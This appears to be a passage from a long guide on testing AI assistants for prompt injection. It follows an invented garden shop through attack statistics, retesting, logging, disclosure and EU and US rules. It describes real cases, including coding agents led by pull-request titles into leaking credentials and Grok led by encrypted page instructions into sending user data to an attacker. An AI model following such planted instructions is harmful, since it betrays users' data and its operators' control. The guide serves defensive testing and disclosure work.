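Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which people made 6,000 failed attempts to attack one person's AI assistant. Taken at face value, that many failures would suggest a success rate of at most 0.05 percent. Willison still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through. The number of attempts is also misleading when many are near-copies, since the shop may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one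 trick than from the first few.

### Where the formula fails

The formula can make repeated attacks look more effective than they are. CAISI tried its attacks on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one try to 80 percent after 25. With *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 25, the formula gives almost exactly 100 percent.

It fails because 57 percent is an average over tasks, some of which may succeed almost every time and others almost never. The invented rates below have the same average as CAISI's and produce nearly the same result after 25 tries.

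| Invented task | Chance in one try | Chance of at least one success in 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 20% | 99.6% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Repeating the attack achieves nothing on task E and was hardly needed on tasks A, B and C. The formula works for each row but not for the average. When tasks have different but fixed rates and the tries are independent, putting the average rate into the formula always overstates the average result of repeated tries.

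The other results for Opus 4.5 have the same problem. A 4.7 percent chance of success per try would give 38 percent after ten tries and 99 percent after 100, but The Decoder reports 33.6 and 63 percent. In the public competition, people made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or roughly 325 for each scenario. With a 0.5 percent chance of success on every attempt, and attempts divided evenly among the scenarios, they should have broken about 80 percent of the scenarios. They broke 35 percent, so the successes must have been concentrated in the easier ones.

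An attacker who learns can do better than the formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues found that an AI attacker did better when it could read the result of each try before writing the next than when it made the same number of tries separately. Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether Argon could use what it had learned in one scenario in another. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon broke 65 percent of scenarios when it could not record new methods and 95 percent when it could, with the same limit of 150 tries per scenario.

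Other increases are harder to interpret. In the test by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time in the first round but 8.3 to 19.0 percent over 15 rounds. The attacker could change its approach after each reply, so learning may have helped. But 15 independent tries with a 1 percent chance each would give a 14 percent chance of at least one success, so the extra tries alone could explain much of the increase. Measuring the benefit of learning requires giving the same number of tries to an attacker that learns and one that doesn't, as the OpenAI researchers did.

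For the support inbox, the shop should let attackers use what they learn and measure their success separately in each scenario after one, ten and 100 tries, instead of calculating the later figures from the first. It can also follow CAISI's method of letting attackers practise on some scenarios and testing the resulting attacks on others. The practice scenarios show whether a determined attacker can find a way in, and the others show how widely the same attack works.

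### Splitting results by severity

The average success rate of 57 percent across CAISI's five tasks does not show which attacks were most harmful or most likely to succeed. One task was to send an innocent email to an untrusted address, while another was to email a user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The ransom attack had a low success rate, but a company would worry much more about it than about the innocent email. Running a malicious program was both harmful and likely to succeed.

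An average can also improve while the danger stays the same. Suppose the garden shop's testers make 100 tries at each of four goals, then change the system prompt and test again. The numbers are invented:

| Attacker's goal | Successes before the change | Successes after it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a rival's spade | 40 | 10 |
| Reveal one customer's address | 2 | 2 |
| Issue a false refund | 1 | 1 |
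| Send out every customer's orders | 0 | 0 |
| Average success rate | 10.75% | 3.25% |

The average fell by more than two thirds because the assistant recommends the rival less often, but customers' addresses are no safer. The zero in the fourth row needs the most attention, because the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent after 100 failed tries, and the harm would be the greatest. The shop should use most of its remaining tries on that row, or use ordinary software to make that action impossible.

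Splitting the results by scenario also helps when choosing a model. In the test by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded an average of 8.3 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 percent against GPT-5.4, which is too close to establish a difference. But in one scenario, they succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. Those two figures are rough, since they are consistent with nine successes in 15 tries and one in 15. Still, a company whose product resembled that scenario would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.4 despite its higher average.

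The type of product can matter as much as the model, so averaging results across products can mislead. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th attempt when the model had no extra safeguards.

### Why a competition's rate doesn't predict incidents

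In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues that a success rate of 0.5 percent is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. If the garden shop's inbox receives 200 emails a day, that rate would mean an average of one hijacking a day only if every email were such an attack.

But 0.5 percent is a share of attacks, and nearly all the emails are ordinary questions about deliveries. The expected number of successful attacks is:

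emails read × share that contain an attack × chance that such an attack works

The shop reads 73,000 emails a year. If one in 10,000 contained an attack, it would receive about seven attacks a year. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, the shop could expect about one successful attack every 27 years. The share of one in 10,000 is invented, and a competition can't supply the real share because everyone in it is attacking.

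The competition's rate may also be wrong for the shop's attackers. Competitors could see the conversation before the planted text and knew which action they had to trigger, so their task was easier than a stranger's. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn, and warn that the results don't show how often real attacks happen.

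Even so, 0.5 percent could be far too low for an attack someone has already perfected. The competition's rate includes the failed drafts that led to a success. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If the shop's seven attackers all used an attack like that, the shop could expect three or four successes a year instead of one in 27 years.

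The number of attacks can also change suddenly. Someone who finds a working attack can send it to the shop 500 times in an afternoon, and the failures won't be independent if every email is the same. The shop can estimate the chance that an attack succeeds by testing its own inbox, but it can only learn how many people attack it by watching what arrives after launch.

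## Retesting, monitoring and reporting flaws after launch

The garden shop's assistant will keep changing after launch, as the model's developer releases new versions and the shop edits the system prompt and adds tools. Each change can make some earlier test results outdated, so the shop needs to know which tests to repeat. It also needs records that let it reconstruct an attack, and a way to get a flaw fixed when the faulty part belongs to another company.

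### Changes that call for new tests

Even a small improvement to a chatbot can make an old flaw worse. Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile image could make Grok, xAI's chatbot, send a user's chat messages to an outside server. According to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, xAI closed the report because it saw no practical impact. After Rehberger's first report, xAI added each user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt, so an attack could then reveal those too.

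| Change | Results it can put out of date | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything that depends on how the model behaves | Harmful and harmless questions, and prompt injection with attacks adapted to the new model |
| Edited system prompt | Refusals, and limits on how the model uses tools | Harmful and harmless questions, and attempts to misuse each tool |
| New tool, or wider permissions | The map of exits, and the damage a hijacked model could do | The map, the assumed-hijack test, and attacks aimed at that tool |
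| New data source | The list of people whose text the model reads | The map, the check on message labels, and refusals with the new documents in place |
| Newly published attack | Scores from tests that did not include it | A harmless version on a copy of the product, adapted if it fails at first |

A model can also change without its customers knowing why. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini chat service that worked much less often in August than in June. The security company couldn't tell whether Google had updated a filter, the model or both. The next change might be for the worse, so the shop could run the same 50 questions and old attacks every week and investigate if the results change. The list is too short to measure security, but it can show that something is different.

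### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the developer announces that it will retire the model behind the shop's support inbox in 60 days. The shop runs the new model on a copy of the inbox with the same system prompt, tools and documents. These results are invented:

| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks adapted to the old model, 300 tries | 12 succeeded | 0 succeeded |
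| Attacks adapted to the new model, 300 tries | Not run | 10 succeeded |
| Harmful questions answered unsafely, out of 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless questions refused, out of 200 | 4 | 14 |

Attacks written for each model succeed 4 and 3.3 percent of the time, which is too close to tell which model is safer. If the shop only replayed its old attacks, it would conclude that the new model was much safer.

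The rise in refusals is more likely to be real. Both models answered the same 200 questions, so the shop can look only at the ones where they differed. Suppose the new model refused 12 questions that the old one answered, and answered two that the old one refused. If the models were equally cautious, each of these 14 questions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would happen only about 1.3 percent of the time. The shop reads the 12 questions and finds that most are about slug pellets. It edits the system prompt to allow such questions, and then has to repeat the 200 questions and the tool tests.

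The results of the assumed-hijack test and the exit checks still hold if the new model has the same tools, so the shop should check that it doesn't come with web search or another tool switched on. If the model comes from a different developer, the shop also has to recheck the message labels, because developers format tool results differently.

The shop can then send a tenth of its emails to the new model while staff approve every reply. It should do this well before the old model's last day, so it can still switch back.

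### What to record

To reconstruct an attack, the shop has to know what the model read, what it did next and what information left the product. Many of the chatbot plugins described earlier didn't show this to their owners.

| Record | What it can establish after an attack |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model read, with its source and role | Whose words the model followed |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and software | Whether testers are reproducing the attack on the same setup |
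| Every tool call, with the actual recipient, amount and data | What the assistant did, and which customers it affected |
| Approvals and blocked calls | Which barriers worked, and who approved what |
| Requests to outside servers | Where the data went |

The log should contain the text itself rather than a link, since the linked content may later change. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) describes an attack that worked through the title of a proposed code change. Afterwards, the attacker could replace the title with an innocent one and delete the agent's public reply. Adversa AI also recommends recording the final values in each tool call, because without them a company can't work out what an agent did.

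Logs can also help the shop notice an attack while it is happening, but searching them for suspicious words produces many false alarms. Suppose a filter flags 90 percent of attacks and 1 percent of ordinary emails. Among the shop's 73,000 emails a year, it would flag about six of the seven attacks assumed earlier and 730 harmless messages. If only about one alert in a hundred is an attack, staff may stop reading the alerts carefully.

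Adversa AI suggests watching for a sequence of events, such as an agent reading outside text, running a program and then contacting an unfamiliar server. The shop could set an alarm for when the assistant reads a customer's email and then tries to write to an address that isn't on that customer's account. This should rarely happen in ordinary work.

An alarm may still come too late if a person has to act on it. In a talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security argued that attacks can unfold in minutes and that monitoring should be able to stop an agent automatically. The shop could have its software disconnect the email tool after several blocked calls in an hour. Fogel also warned that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands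 already on the list. The shop should therefore record permitted actions as well as blocked ones.

### How logging conflicts with privacy

A complete log contains a second copy of customers' names, addresses and complaints, which gives an attacker another place to look for them. An attacker can also use a log to get secrets out of a system. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the security engineer Aonan Guan describes getting a coding agent to reveal a project's credentials, which then appeared in its activity log, where an attacker could read them and the project's owners would rarely look.

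Deleting logs quickly protects customers but can destroy evidence of an attack. At Cline, the attacker planted the hostile title 20 days before using the stolen credential, so a company that kept its logs for two weeks would already have deleted the record of how the attack began. The shop could keep the full text of messages for 60 days where only two employees can read it, and keep a record of tool calls, without customers' names, for a year. If an alarm goes off, it can keep the related messages for longer. It should also remove passwords and card numbers before anything reaches the log.

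Another option is to replace old messages with fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from the text. Identical messages produce the same code, so the shop could later check whether a known hostile email had reached it in March. But changing a single character changes the code, and attackers often reword their messages. Fingerprints also protect short pieces of data, such as postcodes, poorly, because someone can calculate the code for every postcode and see which one matches.

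### Who can fix a flaw

If someone reports that the shop's inbox can be hijacked, the shop should first limit the damage, for example by having staff approve every reply. It can then replace one part at a time to find the cause. If the model on its own also follows the planted instruction in an invented email, the shop should tell the model's developer. If a hand-written tool call can extract private data, the fault is in the software around the model. Often both are true, and each company can then blame the other.

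Guan's reports on three coding tools show how this can happen. In October 2025, Guan told Anthropic that Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed code changes on GitHub, would follow instructions in the title of a change. The tool put the title directly into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands and access credentials. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then found similar flaws in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

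| Company | Payment | Response | What Guan considers unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and updated its documentation | Other commands can reveal the same credentials |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | The agent has the same tools as before |
| GitHub | $500 | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the flaw an architectural limitation | The agent reads outsiders' text where it can also reach credentials |

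Guan's account describes the payments and the first responses. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the details of Google's fix and reports that Guan did not attempt a full attack on Anthropic's tool after the repair.

Anthropic told Guan that the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation recommends that project owners approve outside contributors' changes before the tool runs. Owners can also keep valuable credentials away from the agent. But only Anthropic can change the tool for everyone, and Guan argues that the company should have allowed the tool only the commands a code reviewer needs. Blocking commands one at a time still lets attackers look for one that isn't blocked.

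### The Grok report

On 3 June 2026, Adversa AI reported a different flaw to xAI and to xAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. If a user asked Grok to summarise a hostile web page, Grok could send the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation to an attacker. The user saw no warning and didn't have to click on anything.

Two boundaries failed. First, the page's instructions were encrypted, so filters could not read them, and Grok decoded them with its own code tool and gave the result more weight than it would have given the page's own text. Second, the software around the model let Grok open a web address containing private data without asking the user.

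Adversa AI says xAI acknowledged its report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August and reproduced the attack on 19 August. It had received no reply when it published on 20 August, 78 days after its first report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data on the day of publication. xAI has apparently issued no public reply since.

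Adversa AI sells protection against such attacks and gives no success rate for this one, but its account is detailed, and it withheld the working attack text. It argues that the software around the model should fix the flaw by checking any outgoing request that contains material from a web page. Only xAI can make that change in Grok's own chat service, but a company that builds a product on xAI's model can add the check to its own software.

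### Public notices and the case for withholding details

Lyons reported on 15 April 2026 that none of the three companies in Guan's case had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, a number that identifies a flaw in a public catalogue. Guan knew that some customers had set their software to stay on a vulnerable version. They don't get repairs automatically, so someone needs to tell them to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that programs which scan a company's software for known flaws can't find flaws that aren't in the catalogue.

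Anthropic did warn users in the tool's public documentation, *Claude Code Security Review*, which says the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks". A project owner who reads this before installing the tool learns of the danger, but one who installed it a year ago probably won't reread the documentation.

There are good reasons to hold back some details. A repair may take months, and criminals can use the text of a working attack in the meantime. The text can also remain useful after a repair. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording. At Cline, the attacker's text closely followed a researcher's experiments.

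This is a reason not to publish attack text, but it doesn't justify keeping customers uninformed. A notice can list the affected versions, the boundary that failed, the data at risk and what to change without including a working example of the attack. Microsoft published its findings about Claude Code GitHub Action on 5 June 2026, a month after Anthropic fixed the flaw.

Long delays are also becoming harder to defend, because AI tools make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives this as the reason Anthropic will introduce a shorter deadline in 2027. Under a 30-day limit, the Grok flaw would have become public in early July.

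### Proposals for better reporting

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for testers and a shared system for passing reports on. A standard report saves a tester from describing one flaw differently to every company. Legal protection, often called a safe harbour, is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Sharing is important because one attack may work on several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a coordination centre that would tag each report with the models and harms involved, so that companies could subscribe to the tags that concern them. A product maker could then learn of a flaw in the model it uses even if the tester didn't know the product existed.

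A later paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), turned part of this plan into working software. The researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and most identified the model only by name. Developers said they also needed to know the version and how the person had reached the model, such as through a website, the API or another company's product. That last detail could determine who has to fix a flaw in the garden shop's inbox.

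FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and coordinators. It also accepts reports of flaws unrelated to security, so a tester could use it to report the toy bear's answer about knives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, public bodies and operators of flaw databases helped to develop it, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

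The three developers' own programmes already include some of what Longpre and colleagues want:

| Reporting channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Coordination with other organisations | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security flaws in Anthropic's systems | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Google's AI programme | Security flaws in Google's systems | No | Yes | Allowed |
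| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security flaws in OpenAI's systems | No | Yes | Allowed |
| OpenAI's content form | Harmful content from OpenAI's systems | No | No | No |

In practice, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' systems could have the same flaw. In 2026 they were still calling for legal protection for testers.

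Most AI companies do less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 of them in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36 percent had no way to report a security flaw. Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope 71 percent of the time, harmful output 45 percent, jailbreaks 27 percent and false answers 17 percent. The study left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the garden shop, and these may well be less prepared.

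A disclosure programme with a narrow scope can leave testers with nowhere to report a flaw. Adversa AI did not report its Gemini attack because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues say Google directs reports of harmful content to separate channels. They found that even experienced researchers often did not know where to report a flaw.

Making reports easier to submit can also overwhelm the people who read them. In October 2026, Google's open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports of product flaws after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). GitHub decided to run separate public and private programmes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A standard form could help if it required evidence that someone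 else can check. The garden shop needs only an email address that staff check every day, a promise not to sue careful testers, and a person who can switch off the assistant's tools.

### What criminals did in 2026

Most of the attacks in this field are demonstrations by researchers, including the thefts from Grok and the three coding tools, and four more that research teams published within ten days in July. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the targets of those four included Claude's browser extension and an agent's memory. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how many attackers are trying.

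There is now evidence of real attempts too. In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October, another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails that also carried hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Underhill (2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks (*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

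Finding a hostile email or website proves that someone attempted an attack, but not that any assistant followed the instructions in it. The best-documented successful attack was on Cline. The Next Web mentions a much more expensive case, in which attackers changed a purchasing agent's memory and it approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article names neither the company nor the attackers, so the claim is hard to check.

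The emails Barracuda found, which contain instructions a model might follow, matter most for the garden shop's support inbox. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common such emails are, so the shop should record how many arrive, how many contain instructions the model follows, and how many lead to a completed action.

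## Dividing the testing between developers, product makers and public bodies

The garden shop can't run every test described so far, and it couldn't fix many of the problems they would reveal. If its model obeys instructions in product reviews, only the model's developer can retrain it. If the shop had bought a chatbot plugin that accepted forged messages, it could only report the flaw and wait for an update. A sensible division gives each test to whoever has access to the part being tested, the skill to test it and the power to fix it.

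Often nobody has the access and skill to test for a fault as well as the ability to fix it. The duty to test should then go to whoever can fix the fault, because access and skill are easier to lend or buy. A model developer can let outsiders try a model before release, and a small company can hire an expert for a week, but only a plugin's maker can send a corrected version to everyone who uses it.

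The table applies this rule. In it, "product maker" means the business that offers the assistant to its own customers. A plugin company also makes a product, but the table lists it separately because its software runs on many other businesses' websites. A business that wrote its own software, as the garden shop did, is also responsible for the plugin company's rows.

| Test | Who should run it | Why | What others should supply |
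|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities and refusals | Model developer | Only the developer can retrain the model | Public bodies and independent testers repeat the most serious tests before release |
| Prompt injection in stand-in products | Model developer | Same reason | Independent testers run the same tasks on every developer's models |
| Message labels and conversation history | Plugin or platform company | Its software assigns the labels | The model developer explains the correct format |
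| Links, images and other exits | Plugin or platform company | It controls what the chat window displays | The product maker lists the outside addresses it needs |
| Map of untrusted text and private data | Product maker | It knows which documents and accounts it has connected | The plugin company states what the plugin reads by default |
| Assumed hijack | Product maker | It sets the permissions | The plugin company provides a safe copy |
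| Harmful or wrong answers | Product maker | It knows its customers and its trade | Public bodies publish sample questions |
| Attacks adapted to the finished product | Independent tester | The work needs rare skills and a fresh eye | Whoever can fix the product pays and gives access |
| Retests when the model changes | Whoever chooses the model version | That company can delay the change or reverse it | The model developer gives notice |
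| Checks that all this happened | Public body | It can demand records and order repairs | Every company keeps its results |

### A florist with a ready-made chatbot

Suppose a florist with two employees pays $20 a month for a chatbot plugin that reads the florist's website and answers customers. Neither employee can read code, and the plugin doesn't show them what it sends to the model. They can still do simple versions of two tests.

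The florist can start by listing what the plugin has access to. Limiting that access is the best substitute for a test the florist can't run. If the website displays customers' comments, the florist can stop the plugin from reading those pages. If the plugin offers to look up orders, the florist can leave that feature off, though customers will then have to phone about their orders. An attacker who hijacks the chatbot could still make it insult a customer or recommend a rival, but couldn't make it reveal addresses it has never received.

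The florist can also test the answers, and is better placed to do so than the plugin company. Customers ask which flowers are safe around pets, and a florist knows that lilies can kill a cat. An employee can type 30 such questions into the chat window, ask the important ones several times, and repeat the whole test when the supplier changes the model. If the chatbot recommends lilies to a cat owner, the florist can correct the web page the chatbot uses, or switch the chatbot off until the supplier fixes it.

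The supplier has to do the rest. The florist can ask where the plugin keeps the conversation history, what role it gives to text from web pages, and who last tested the product by attacking it. But an employee who can't read code has no way to check the answers. A dated summary from an independent tester, naming the version tested and the faults not yet fixed, would be more useful than the supplier's answers.

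The supplier can afford such a test. Suppose it costs $30,000 and the plugin has 5,000 customers. Each customer's share would be $6, while the florist would have to pay the full $30,000 to commission the same test alone. If the supplier offers no evidence, the florist can keep private data away from the chatbot or do without the chatbot.

### Who should carry the duty

A handful of companies train the leading models and employ many of the people who know how to attack them. Their customers are far more numerous. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*). A regulator can't get to know 18,000 customers as well as it can get to know a few model developers.

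The paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, deals with companies that fine-tune someone else's model or modify it in other ways, such as adding software that turns it into an agent. It leaves out companies that use a model unchanged. The garden shop's inbox agent would arguably be covered, but the florist would not.

Williams and colleagues consider three policies:

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
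|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | The regulator can act against whoever created the danger | Small companies bear a heavy burden and may know too little about the model to find the danger |
| Make the original developers guard against risky modifications | Few companies to supervise | Developers can't foresee every modification and may forbid harmless ones |
| Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance | No new regulator or law | Companies may have too little reason to prevent harm |

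They recommend guidance for everyone and rules requiring the original developers to take steps such as vetting customers or monitoring how those customers fine-tune a model. They would add duties for companies further along the chain only if those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level and the duties would meaningfully reduce it. They concede that verified cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" when they wrote, which weakens the case for broad regulation of these companies.

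One of their suggestions is that a developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. A company that modifies the model might then only have to show that it has stayed within those conditions. This would help the garden shop directly. For example, a developer could state that its prompt injection results hold only if outside text arrives as tool results and a person approves every email. The shop could check both conditions in a day, whereas measuring the model's resistance would take hundreds of attacks.

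Williams and colleagues suggest criteria for deciding whom to regulate, including a company's number of employees and the computing power it used to modify a model. These two criteria suit dangerous abilities better than data leaks. A plugin company with three employees and no computing power of its own could put the same faulty message labels on thousands of websites, so the number of sites or customers would be a better guide for that kind of fault.

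There is a case for giving more of the duty to the platforms between developers and shops, because testing a few platforms would cover many websites. In their study of website chatbots, Kaya and colleagues found 17 plugins on 17,474 websites. A platform can also make the safe choice the default, for example by keeping conversation histories on its server and leaving out visitors' comments unless the owner asks for them.

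Bad defaults spread just as easily, as Anthropic's official example for sorting bug reports showed. The company running a platform may also leave a fault in place because a popular feature depends on it, and it won't know that a particular florist's customers keep cats. Product makers therefore can't leave all the testing to the platform, even if they lack the expertise for most of it.

If everyone concentrates on testing products, model developers may have an excuse to do less. Before the EU passed its AI Act, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might put it to high-risk uses, according to documents that TIME published in 2023. The argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on context. It is partly true, but it was also convenient for a company that would otherwise have faced more duties.

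Customers would be much worse off if developers stopped working on their models' resistance, because the differences PromptArmor found between models are far too large for a shop to close by editing its system prompt. Product makers, in turn, can point to a model's good system card as an excuse when their own software leaks data. If only one company could have fixed a fault, a fair rule would not let it use another company's test results as an excuse.

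### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and for AI systems, the products built on them. The company that develops a system and offers it under its own name is the provider, and a business that uses the system is a deployer. The plugin company is therefore normally the provider of the florist's chatbot, and the florist is a deployer. The garden shop is a provider because it built its own assistant.

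The Act covers model developers based outside the EU if they put their models on the EU market, as Article 2 makes clear in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the dates. It came into force on 27 July 2026, and the law firm Steptoe stresses that it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The main duties that affect testing are now:

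| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from | Reaches products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, and inform companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 | Only through information |
| 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, including by attacking it; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | No |
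| 50 | Providers of chatbots, among others | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but requires no safety test |
| 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Test the system before sale and protect it against attacks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs | Same dates | Yes |

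*Article 113, EU AI Act* sets the start date for Articles 53 and 55 and delayed fines for model developers until 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 is the main link between testing by developers and testing by product makers. The developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and how it works with other software, but not safety test results. The developer must also document its evaluation results for the authorities, who can ask to see them. The garden shop can therefore ask about the model's weaknesses,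 but it has no clear right to the prompt injection scores. Openly released models without systemic risk are largely exempt from these duties, so a shop that uses a small free model may get even less information.

Article 55 applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models by attacking them, but the purpose is to find risks that could affect the EU as a whole. A leak of one shop's customer list would fall far below that level.

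The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signatories complete a standard form for each model and agree to answer product makers' requests for necessary information, normally within 14 days. Its safety chapter focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also says that an assessment should consider the software that others will foreseeably build the model into, which gives developers a reason to test stand-in products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

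A product maker that changes a model enough can take on the developer's duties. Williams and colleagues note that the Act allows for this, but that the EU's AI Office expected it to affect very few companies. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, the usual test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the garden shop fine-tuned a leading model on its old support emails, it would use a tiny fraction of that.

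The Act requires tests of finished products only if they are high-risk. A system that filters job applications is high-risk, so the provider would have to test the one used by the recruiter whose model followed instructions hidden in a CV. The amendments delayed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date confirmed by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as some machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. A garden shop's assistant isn't normally high-risk, so the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether it leaks addresses or gives dangerous advice.

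Other EU laws partly fill this gap. Williams and colleagues mention the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring the tests a plugin needs. Once its main duties apply, manufacturers will have to test their products' security regularly.

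Enforcement is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most products that run on another company's model. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office among that year's changes. If the garden shop's assistant leaks data because the model followed instructions in a review and the shop's software then displayed a hostile image, both the AI Office and a national authority might have to investigate.

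### American standards, laws and bills

The United States has no single law like the AI Act. Its measures differ in whether they impose any duty and in whether they cover finished products:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who has to act | Reaches products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way, with voluntary standards | Nobody | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Developers of the largest models | No |
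| New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws | Enacted | Developers of the largest models | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Companies that offer companion chatbots | Yes, but not customer service bots |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers of frontier models | Only indirectly |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers of advanced models | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models | Possibly, through liability |

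CAISI began the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, shared open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. It is more relevant to the garden shop's problems than most of the legislation, which covers only models. The standards are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury expects them to influence what buyers ask for and how supervisors treat companies. A bank's regulator, for instance, could ask whether the bank's agent met them. The florist would benefit if plugin companies adopted the same standards to win larger customers.

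The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, which has applied since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risks, so it doesn't apply to smaller harms such as the theft of a customer's address.

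California also has laws on chatbots, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes. One covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or friendship. The company that offers such a chatbot, regardless of who trained the model, must have a procedure for dealing with users who mention suicide and must take extra precautions with users it knows are minors. The law doesn't cover chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, so it would not apply to the florist's chatbot.

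*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three substantial bills that Congress was considering in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its rules on chatbots.

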